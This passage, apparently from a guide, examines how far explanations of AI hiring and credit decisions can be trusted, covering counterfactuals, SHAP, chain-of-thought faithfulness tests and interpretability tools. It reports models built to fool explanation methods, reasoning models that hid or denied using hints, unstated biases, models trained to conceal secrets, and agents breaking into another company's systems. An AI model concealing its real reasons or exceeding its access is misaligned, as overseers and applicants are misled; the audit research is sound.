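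"Smallest" is harder to define for text. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measures the distance between two texts by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other, relative to the length of the longer text. If an edit is one character, changing "7 months" to "24 months" takes two edits, while deleting a sentence about a career break may take eighty. Yet the applicant would need well over a year to make the two-edit change in real life.

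Several equally small changes can also support different explanations. Suppose the applicant would have reached 7 with fourteen months of payroll experience instead of seven, with a payroll certificate, or without the line about her career break. The first suggests that she needs more experience, the second that she needs a qualification, and the third that the system penalised her for looking after a child. All three explanations are true, and the employer chooses which to send her. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warn that this choice gives decision makers unchecked power.

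The choice of software can have the same effect. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows ten counterfactual algorithms giving widely different explanations for the same applicant in an Australian credit dataset. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* had already suggested offering people several different explanations. That helps, though an employer could still leave the career break out of all of them.

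The smallest change is the least dependable because it only just crosses the model's decision boundary. Mayne and colleagues put their income question to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, in 50 different wordings. Its predictions were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary, which is where the smallest change ends up. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, found a related problem when several models are about equally accurate. Changes that make an applicant resemble many real cases held up better from one model to another than the smallest changes did, but they require her to change more. An employer that tells an applicant what change would have been enough should therefore add a margin to the smallest one.

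### How well the methods hold up in tests

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six attribution methods, including LIME, gradients and SHAP (the best-known software for Shapley values), to the same predictions. For an older type of neural network that classified news articles, they compared the eleven words each method ranked highest. Most pairs of methods placed the same word at the same rank less than 10% of the time. The methods agreed more on tables with few columns. Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had encountered such conflicts at work. In a separate survey, 86% of responses either used an arbitrary rule to choose between conflicting explanations, such as picking a favourite method, or offered no way to choose.

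Disagreement alone does not prove that the methods are wrong, since they may measure different things. A more serious problem is that people draw conclusions from the explanations that they do not support. Suppose a model's score rises until an applicant has five years of experience and then falls, because the model treats longer careers as a sign of overqualification. An applicant with twelve years scores 60, and the average applicant scores 50. If experience is the only feature, its Shapley value is +10. She might conclude that more experience would raise her score, but another year would lower it.

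Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this problem is general. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule based only on Shapley values or Integrated Gradients is guaranteed to beat random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output. An attribution of zero also does not mean that the model ignores the feature. Because the theorem concerns the worst case, they also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were almost always close to random guessing. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets.

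*Shapley in Context* (2026) is more favourable. It finds Shapley values reliable for interpreting how language models handle financial text, because they respect principles that experts expect to hold, mainly about outputs that only rise or only fall as a feature increases. The two results are compatible, because the example of the twelve-year career cannot arise if a score never falls as experience grows. But an employer can't assume that a hosted model scores this way without testing it.

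A study of hiring scores suggests that in some systems each feature affects the score largely independently of the others. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) had Google's hosted Gemini 2.0 Flash rate 10,800 invented freelancer profiles against 16 projects, three times each, for more than 518,000 ratings. They varied skills, experience, daily rate and other attributes independently. A weighted sum of these attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, and some of the largest penalties were for too little experience. Repeated runs gave different scores for only 2.5% of the profile-project pairs. Attribution is more reliable when a score behaves like a sum, because each feature then adds about the same amount whatever else is present. However, the profiles were neater than most CVs, and an average weight does not establish what lowered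 one person's score.

Test results are less encouraging for methods that score how much each word matters to a language model's prediction. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared seven existing methods with random scores on two small open-weight models. They blanked out words with probabilities set by each method's scores and measured how far the model's prediction moved. When they mostly kept the high-scoring words, every method beat random scores on average. When they mostly removed those words, three methods did worse than random on one model and two did worse on the other.

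Huang and Chan also found a flaw in an earlier version of this test. On film reviews, random scores did better than several established methods because the random scores kept about 80 words of each review, while the gradient methods kept about 20. A vendor's claim that its explanations passed a faithfulness test is therefore weak evidence without details of the test.

The direction of an effect seems harder to recover than its size. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's scores with the effects of altering 116 internal features of a language model, rather than words in its input. The correlation was about 0.26 for how much a feature mattered and close to zero for whether it pushed the output up or down. A rejection letter that got the direction wrong would tell the applicant that something in their favour had counted against them.

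Retraining a model can also change its explanations. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when two features are closely correlated, no ranking of their importance can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. In their example, a lender retrains a credit model 20 times on the same data. SHAP ranks income as the main factor about half the time and the ratio of debt to income the other half. They conclude that chance determines which reason appears in a refusal letter.

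That conclusion goes a little too far. If the model that refused the applicant relied on income, then income is the right reason, even if another training run would have produced a model that relied on debt. The proposed remedy is to average each feature's SHAP values across at least 25 retrained models, which a deployer cannot do with a hosted model. The averages would also describe the average model instead of the one that made the decision. The finding is still a good reason to repeat the tests whenever the provider changes the model.

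### Models built to fool the explanation

LIME and SHAP explain a model by testing it on artificial inputs, so a dishonest developer can build a model that detects those inputs and responds to them differently. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), using records of criminal defendants. Their classifier used race to make predictions about real people, but switched to a harmless feature when a second component detected the artificial inputs. The explanations therefore pointed to that feature instead of race. *SHLIME* (2025) is one of several later attempts at a defence.

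A language model may treat a CV with many parts missing differently from a complete one, even if the recruiting vendor never intended it to. Realistic edits, such as changing the dates or a qualification in an otherwise intact CV, avoid most of this problem and make deliberate deception harder.

### What an employer can safely tell the applicant

The safest statement an employer can make is a report of what it changed in a test and how often the result changed. Attribution scores are useful for choosing what to test. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend querying the model directly once the user has a precise question, although the number of queries needed depends on how broad the question is. They estimate that checking a model for sensitivity to any small change across ten features could take about 20,000 evaluations. Checking a few specific edits to one CV takes hundreds.

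The test should use the output that decided the case. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models that screen CVs, found that a model may change a CV's score without changing its recommendation to shortlist or reject. In the running example, what matters is whether the score reaches 7. The employer might get results like these:

| Version of the applicant's CV | Runs scoring 7 or higher, out of 100 |
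|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 |
| 24 months of payroll experience instead of 7 | 81 |
| No mention of the career break | 34 |
| Payroll certificate added | 22 |

The employer could now write that limited payroll experience was the main factor among those it tested. The dashboard's reason was correct but incomplete, because removing the career break nearly tripled her chances. That 22-percentage-point difference is almost four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 10-point difference for the certificate is less than twice the standard error, so the employer would need more runs before mentioning it.

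These results apply to one CV and one version of the model. They do not rule out untested factors or establish that the career break matters for other applicants. If the employer had relied on an attribution score instead, a score near zero for the career break would not have been evidence that the system ignored it.

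## Explanations that language models give of their own answers

The employer made 400 model calls to test four versions of one applicant's CV. Asking the model why it gave her a 6 would take one call and produce a fluent paragraph. The reason on the vendor's dashboard, "limited payroll experience", may well have come from such a request. Many researchers also treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using such reasoning present it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

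### Before the answer, after it, or in summary

A chain of thought is reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. The model works from all the text so far, so anything in the chain of thought can affect the answer. If a model gives a CV a score of 6 and then writes a justification, the justification cannot have affected the score. The model uses the CV, the instructions and the 6 itself to produce a plausible reason for a 6. If someone changed the 6 to an 8 and asked again, the model would probably justify the 8.

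Asking for an explanation a week later is worse, because the answer comes from a new run, and possibly a new version of the model, rather than the run that produced the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, points out that explanations can vary between runs on identical input. For example, the explanation might cite payroll experience in one run and the career break in the next.

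With a hosted model, the employer often cannot read the full chain of thought. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models provide the raw text, but its hosted models do not, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. Anthropic tells developers that the reasoning text they see is always a summary, and that many of its models return no reasoning text by default. Its *extended thinking* guide says that the summaries preserve the key ideas, though the method of summarising may change. A summary might still leave out a passing remark about a career break, and the employer could not check it against the full text.

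### Testing with a planted cue

The usual test of faithfulness plants a cue that ought to be irrelevant. A researcher runs each case with and without the cue, finds the answers that the cue changed, and counts how many of the accompanying explanations mention it:

faithfulness rate = changed answers whose explanation mentions the cue ÷ all answers the cue changed

Suppose the employer takes 100 CVs that score 7 or higher and adds a recruiter's note to each: "I doubt this one is worth an interview." Twenty now score below 7, and the explanations for five of them mention the note, a rate of 25%. The calculation leaves out the other 80 CVs, although an explanation that attributed the score to the note would also be wrong for any of those.

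Scores vary between runs, so some of the 20 CVs might have dropped below 7 in a second run without the note. If four would have, the note changed only about 16 results. Assuming the five mentions are all among those 16, the rate rises to 5/16, or 31%.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a mention. For example, "The recruiter left a note" is a weaker mention than "I lowered the score because of the note". Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026) that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

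### What the tests have found

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. As Young recounts, they planted cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The cues swayed models' answers on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the chains of thought did not mention the cues.

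Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out these hints tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned them, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily a better one. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also describes cases in which reasoning models relied on a hint but wrote that they had not seen one.

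Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by type of hint, and was only 35.5% for hints about an earlier answer. A model that screens job applicants may therefore not mention that it was influenced by a record of the employer rejecting the same applicant last year.

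A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), compared models' reasoning with their visible answers. Among 10,506 responses that gave the wrong answer suggested by a hint, 55.4% contained words related to the hint only in the reasoning, 32.4% in both places, and 11.8% in neither. The word lists included ordinary terms such as "source" and "pattern", so some matches probably had nothing to do with the hint. But the gap is too large to dismiss. In 819 such responses from GPT-OSS-120B, none of the visible answers contained a listed word. A vendor's dashboard that shows only the visible answer may therefore leave out information found in the model's reasoning.

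In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) ran a test that is closer to CV screening, where a model has to infer age or sex from a document, than planting a hint in a quiz question. They gave 15 open-weight models, including recent large ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, questions on which the user's views might tilt the answer. Those views appeared either in a plain summary or in raw material such as emails, and reached the model either in the user's message or through a software tool. Every model was less likely to record its decision to tailor the answer when the views appeared in raw material, and also less likely when they came through a tool. A recruiting product that fetches CVs from a database would combine both conditions, although the study tested users' opinions and not applicants' characteristics.

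Gema and colleagues also measured how often influence goes unrecorded across all cases:

unrecorded influence = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those that record it)

For the recruiter's note, this is 0.20 × 0.75, or 15% of the CVs. In the study, the figure was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages, depending on the model.

Asking models to give the source of every relevant piece of information and its effect on the answer did not reliably help. The gap between tool results and messages narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because unrecorded influence rose for messages. GPT-5.6-Luna, a hosted model used as a monitor, ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71% to 73% of the time, and access to the reasoning as well as the answer improved this by at most two percentage points.

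### Biases that the reasoning leaves out

Hint tests only cover cues that someone thought to plant. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for other cues, applied to hiring, loan and university admission decisions by seven models from 2025. A language model reads 30 of the applications and proposes attributes that might affect decisions, such as formal writing or the ethnicity a name suggests. Software then produces two versions of each application, one promoting the attribute and one removing it, and the model under test decides on both. The attribute counts as an unstated bias if it shifts decisions in one direction more than chance would explain and the model's reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

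The hiring task had 1,336 CVs paired with job descriptions. Suppose that replacing men's names with women's gains 70 applicants an interview and loses 30 theirs. The net effect is 40 out of 1,336, or 3 percentage points. McNemar's test, which the study used, asks whether 100 flips would plausibly split 70 to 30 by chance:

(70 − 30)² / (70 + 30) = 16

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level for a single attribute. Testing 20 attributes makes a false positive more likely, so the threshold rises to about 9.1, which the statistic of 16 still exceeds. If the model's reasoning cites gender in only ten of the 100 flipped pairs, the bias counts as unstated.

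In hiring, Arcuschin and colleagues found unstated biases of about 3 to 5 percentage points. Five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, in line with what Karvonen and Marks had found by hand on the same CVs. Anti-discrimination law can apply whichever group benefits.

In a test on loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, the reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. A single pair can flip by chance, so the evidence for the bias comes from all 2,500 applications. A lender that copied the first explanation into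 a refusal letter would cite a factor the model did consider, but could omit the one that changed the decision.

The method misses biases that the proposing model never suggests. When the researchers planted secret biases in a model's instructions, the search found 85% of them. Some models also disclose more than others. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Race can still affect a decision when the response mentions it, but the mention makes that effect much easier to find.

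### When written reasoning is informative

Reasoning text can be useful even if it is incomplete. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compares it to a scratchpad, and METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) suggests it may contain enough information for developers to monitor their models. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), earlier work found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. In other cases, a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer.

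Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. They cut the text short to see whether the answer changes, or insert an error to see whether the rest of the text follows it, as in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). The employer could change "seven months" in the reasoning to "three years" and let the model continue. If the score stayed at 6, the sentence about experience probably had little effect on it. The employer would need an interface that lets it write part of the model's reasoning, which in practice usually means using an open-weight model.

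A model may well need written steps to add up months across several jobs, but probably not to form an overall impression of a CV. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) shows that written reasoning can leave things out even when the model could not have reached its answer without it. For example, a model could count the months correctly, rely on the total, and still deduct a point for the career break without writing that down.

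*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. That is a reasonable defence if the purpose is to monitor a model for dangerous behaviour. It helps less with a refusal letter, because Regulation B does not let a lender leave out a principal reason, even if the explanation it gives is accurate.

### Do explanations help people predict the model?

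Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used a test that needs no planted cue. If an explanation is faithful, it should help an observer predict how the model will decide a similar case. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of an observer's wrong predictions that the explanations eliminate, so an observer who predicts 80 of 100 decisions correctly without the explanations and 86 with them has a gain of 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases on subjects such as heart disease and whether an employee would leave. The observers were other language models. Every model's explanations improved the observers' predictions, with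 gains between 11% and 37%.

Much of this benefit remained when the researchers replaced the model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The average gain was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points lower.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it chose to swerve. The principle sounded neutral, and only the second case showed that it did not explain the choice.

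Models do worse when they have to specify the change that would alter their answer. In their earlier work on decision boundaries, Mayne and colleagues found that models tend to propose changes so large that they trivially alter the answer. Asking for the smallest change made the proposals less likely to alter it, and telling the models to predict their own behaviour first did not significantly help. An employer should therefore not forward a model's reply about what would have got the applicant a 7.

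### Training models to report more accurately

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a model for reasoning that let a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed input. On a set of logic problems, the share of cue-influenced answers that the second model could identify rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The training beat every prompt Hase and Potts tried by at least 25 points on a combined score for catching influence and avoiding false alarms. It is meant to make models report when they rely on a cue, but they may still rely on it.

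The improvement was largely limited to planted cues in favour of an answer, for which the combined score rose from 34% to 72%. On general questions without planted cues, predictions improved by only about two points. For cues against an answer, such as a comment marking it as incorrect, the combined score rose only from 53% to 57%. This smaller gain may be a problem for explaining rejections, which often depend on something that counted against the applicant.

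Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models on more varied material. An automated investigator looked for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, edited each prompt, and measured how often the behaviour changed. The models then learned to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their response. They improved substantially, even on types of prompt absent from training. Training them to write free-form explanations worked less well. Those explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

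Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that a model has special access to its own workings, because a different model trained on the same data predicted its behaviour just as well. Their test used two models with only about eight billion parameters each, and larger models may differ. The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found suggests that models do have some special access, but that advantage is too small for an employer to rely on.

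Other studies compare reported and actual preferences numerically. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) trained models on the choices of 100 invented people, then asked them to report the preferences behind those choices. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), which uses a similar design, defines faithfulness as the correlation between the preferences a model reports and those its choices reveal. A vendor could apply this measure to hiring by asking its model how much weight it gives each criterion and comparing the answers with weights estimated from thousands of the model's scores.

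Explanations that a model has been trained to give can also go out of date. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), one small model's explanations kept up with its changing behaviour only when about 70% or more of the training examples matched its current behaviour. An employer that uses a hosted model through a vendor usually cannot do this training itself, so it would have to ask for evidence that the current version was trained this way.

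### Whether the employer can send the explanation

The employer should not send a model's own explanation as the principal reason without testing it. The explanation is easy to obtain and can suggest what to test. It is more useful for this if the model wrote it before the score, in the run that decided the case, so the vendor needs to save the text during that run.

The employer should first compare the explanation with the original CV. If the explanation cites seven months of payroll experience and the CV shows three years, the explanation may still be faithful, because the system may have counted only seven months when it scored the application. The employer should then have the application rescored instead of sending a letter.

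If the facts are right, the employer can change the cited factor and score the CV again. For the applicant whose chance of reaching 7 rose from 12% to 81% with more payroll experience, 20 runs of each version would be enough, because the standard error of the 69-point difference would be about 11 percentage points. Doing this for all 450 rejected applicants would take 18,000 calls. If the change makes no clear difference, the employer should not cite that factor.

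This check does not show what the explanation left out. Removing the career break raised the same applicant's chance from 12% to 34%, but 20 runs of each version would probably not be enough to detect that difference. The employer can test such factors across many applicants, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, and examine individual cases more closely where it finds an effect. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of one automated investigation, with 5 to 15 edits, at $1 to $2, so investigating all 450 rejections would cost $450 to $900, though long CVs could cost more. The tests should use the same prompt as the real decisions, because asking for a rationale may change the scores.

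An employer that sees only the dashboard, without test results from the vendor for the individual decision, does not know whether "limited payroll experience" is the principal reason and should not tell the applicant that it is.

A different design would avoid part of the problem. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into computer code and the code produces the answer. A recruiting product could similarly have the model extract the months of payroll experience and the certificates from each CV, then use a fixed formula to calculate the score. The employer would then know exactly how each fact affected the score. The model could still extract a fact wrongly, but the applicant could check it against her CV. However, the score would not reflect anything the formula's designers left out, which may include the information the employer bought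 a language model to assess.

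## Explanations drawn from inside the model

A model's written explanation of an applicant's score can omit her career break even if the break lowered the score. The model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing her CV, may still contain a trace of the break. Each of a language model's layers produces a long list of these numbers for every token. A CV of 1,200 tokens yields 360 million of them in a model with 60 layers and lists of 5,000 numbers. Researchers have developed several ways to extract readable information from activations, all of which require access to them.

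### Probes for a single concept

A linear probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a particular concept is present in an activation. Its input is *h*, the list of numbers from one layer at one token, and its output is a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The probe multiplies each number in *h* by its weight in *w*, sums the results and adds a constant *b*. To build a probe for career breaks, the employer could take 1,000 CVs with a break and 1,000 without, record the activation at the last token of each, and fit *w* and *b* so that *p* is near 1 for CVs with a break and near 0 for the others. For example, an activation with only three numbers (2, −1 and 0.5), weights of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, and a constant of −0.5 would give a total of 0.6 and a probability of 65%.

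Probes take little compute and are often very accurate on the kind of data used to fit them, but they can fail on other data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, fitted probes to distinguish lies from honest replies in four open-weight language models. They measured how often a probe ranks a random lie above a random honest reply, which would be 50% by chance. With the most data and access, the average was 99% on the type of lie used for fitting and 67% on other types. A career-break probe could have the same weakness. If most of the CVs with breaks came from women, for example, the probe might partly detect sex.

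### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs someone to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of possible concepts, called features, from a large collection of activations. An encoder turns the activation *h* into a list of feature strengths *f*, most of them zero, and a decoder uses that list to rebuild the activation as ĥ. In the standard version, training minimises

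‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features. Suppose λ is 0.1. An encoding with an error of 2 and feature strengths that sum to 5 costs 2.5. A more accurate one with an error of 1.8 and strengths that sum to 9 costs 2.7, so training favours the sparser encoding.

The output is a list of unnamed features, such as "feature 20,417, strength 3.1". A person or another model labels each feature after looking at the texts that activate it most. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that training rewards only reconstruction, so nothing ensures that the features are readable. The label may also describe something that tends to accompany the real trigger. For example, a feature labelled "employment gap" might respond to any missing date.

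In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with simpler ones built directly on activations, using 113 tasks. When they picked the best method for each task on validation data, the autoencoder classifiers were chosen for 14 tasks, and including them among the options slightly lowered average accuracy on new data. Including them also didn't help when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

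The gap remained a year later. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations whose true features are known. Ordinary probes averaged an F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases found, and 1 is perfect.) An employer that already suspects career breaks are affecting the model's outputs should therefore use a probe. Autoencoders are more useful for suggesting concepts nobody thought to look for.

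### Tracing the route to an answer

Circuit tracing is meant to show how features combine to produce a particular output. *Circuit Tracing* describes training a more interpretable component, called a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for part of the model. Researchers run one prompt through the resulting replacement model and draw an attribution graph, in which arrows lead from the input tokens through the active features to one output token. For the rejected applicant, the arrows might lead from the dates on her CV to a feature for short experience and then to the token "6".

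Šekrst and Geld recount the best-known example. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph showed a "Texas" feature becoming active before the answer "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". Without that experiment, the graph would have been only a hypothesis, partly because it describes the replacement model rather than the original.

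In 2025, the method's developers at Anthropic found that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Newer transcoders still leave large gaps. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four designs on 100 prompts and measured the share of influence from input to output that passes only through features a person can inspect. The best design scored 0.617, so about 38% of the influence passed through at least one "error node", a part of the computation that the transcoder failed to reproduce. The score measures coverage rather than insight, so it does not show whether the method now gives satisfying insight into more than a quarter of prompts. But an employer with such a graph could not rule out that the career break had its effect through the part the transcoder failed to reproduce.

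### Turning activations into sentences

Newer methods use a second language model to describe activations in words. An activation oracle takes the activations and a question, such as whether the applicant has had a career break, and writes an answer. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports training oracles on about a million examples, then testing them on models that other researchers had trained to conceal information. The oracle recovered a secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. For hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%.

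These oracles often give wrong answers without expressing doubt, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. An oracle can also reconstruct the CV's text from the activations and answer from that, which reveals nothing about how the model processed it. To discourage this, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) uses training questions that are hard to answer from the text alone. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so a "no" about career breaks might mean only that the oracle cannot detect them.

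A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in text without being given a question. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short description, and another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to three Claude models, including Opus 4.6. The rebuilt activations explained 60% to 80% of the variance, meaning that their squared error was 60% to 80% lower than if the reconstructor had always guessed the average activation.

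The descriptions still contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more often true. A description of the applicant as "returning to work after time away" would therefore deserve more trust than one that adds "she left a bank in 2021". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which studied different models, found that unsupported details increased as the descriptions became more useful. It also proposes a training signal that keeps most of the benefit while limiting the growth in unsupported details.

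Šekrst and Geld raise the more basic objection that a description can contain enough information to reconstruct an activation without being true, just as a file number can identify an applicant without describing her. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly answer this, because they also checked their findings by other means. For example, one description suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

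### Presence is not use

Even if a probe shows with near certainty that the model represents the applicant's career break, that information may affect the model's summary of her CV but not her score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) argues that what a reader can decode from an activation often differs from what the model is sensitive to. A principal reason must have affected the decision, so detecting the career break inside the model is not enough to show that it was one.

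To test whether the model used a concept, researchers change the activation partway through a run and let the computation continue. If *u* is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, they can remove it with

h′ = h − (h·u)u

or strengthen it by adding a multiple of *u*. They can also copy in the activation from a matched CV without the career break. If the score changes, and changes of the same size in random directions have little effect, the model probably used something along that direction. If the score stays the same, the model may still have used a copy of the information in another layer or at another token.

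Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, ran this kind of test on hiring. They took the average activation for sentences in which people present themselves as experts and subtracted the average for sentences from novices. They then pushed three open-weight models in each direction while the models made hiring decisions for an IT job from 111 CVs with names that signalled sex and race.

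| Model | Hired, pushed towards "expert" | Hired, unchanged | Hired, pushed towards "novice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |

The direction clearly affects decisions. Fuentes and Mueller also found that the models' internal readings of expertise differed between demographic groups, although hiring rates did not differ significantly. They conclude that tests of behaviour can underestimate the distinctions a model makes internally.

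Another possibility is that the natural differences between groups are much smaller than the artificial pushes, and too small to turn a "yes" into a "no". In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise readings than accepted ones, so a low reading would be a poor explanation for a rejection. The sample could also have been too small to reveal a real difference in hiring. For two independent groups of 111 CVs with hiring rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is almost 7 percentage points, so a bias of 3 to 5 points, like those Arcuschin and colleagues found in their larger test, could easily go unnoticed.

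In other cases, internal readings match the model's behaviour. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that language models penalised disabled candidates in hiring decisions and favoured women and Black candidates. Alignment training, which developers use to shape a model's behaviour, had shifted the internal representation of disability towards lower odds of being hired, and the representations of gender and race towards higher odds. This is stronger evidence than an internal difference alone, because the decisions changed too.

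### Who can get the activations

According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a company that deploys someone else's model typically has logs and prompts but no weights. The employer in the example may not even have the logs and prompts. Goyal and colleagues report that AI companies resist giving more access because of trade secrets and privacy. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the outside investigators had six days and could not query the main model involved. An employer asking about one rejected applicant is unlikely to get more time or access.

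Anthropic's publicly released tools are for open-weight models. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) introduces a library that produces attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published natural language autoencoders for several. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced the collaboration that makes these autoencoders available through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals. An employer that wants the same tools for a hosted model should ask before signing whether the provider will supply them, and for which version of the model. The employer should also ask whether it can change activations, since reading them does not establish what the model used.

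With an open-weight model, the employer can do all this itself, but the resources needed vary widely. A probe needs little more than labelled CVs. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters in 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor. For a model with 70 billion parameters, training took the equivalent of 90 hours on one such processor. The main stage of training a natural language autoencoder on a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 processors, or 576 processor-hours.

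Using the autoencoder also takes a lot of compute. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 1,200-token CV at a single layer would produce about 600,000 tokens. The employer would have to choose a few token positions and might miss the important one.

Many companies fine-tune an open-weight model on their own data, and a published autoencoder may not suit the altered copy. According to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), training a new verbalizer for each copy would cost more than the audit. In the paper's tests, verbalizers were applied unchanged to copies trained to hint at different secret words. The same text produced different descriptions for different copies, so the descriptions depended on the activations and not just on the text. This result is encouraging, but learning to hint at a secret word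 changes a model much less than learning to assess job applicants.

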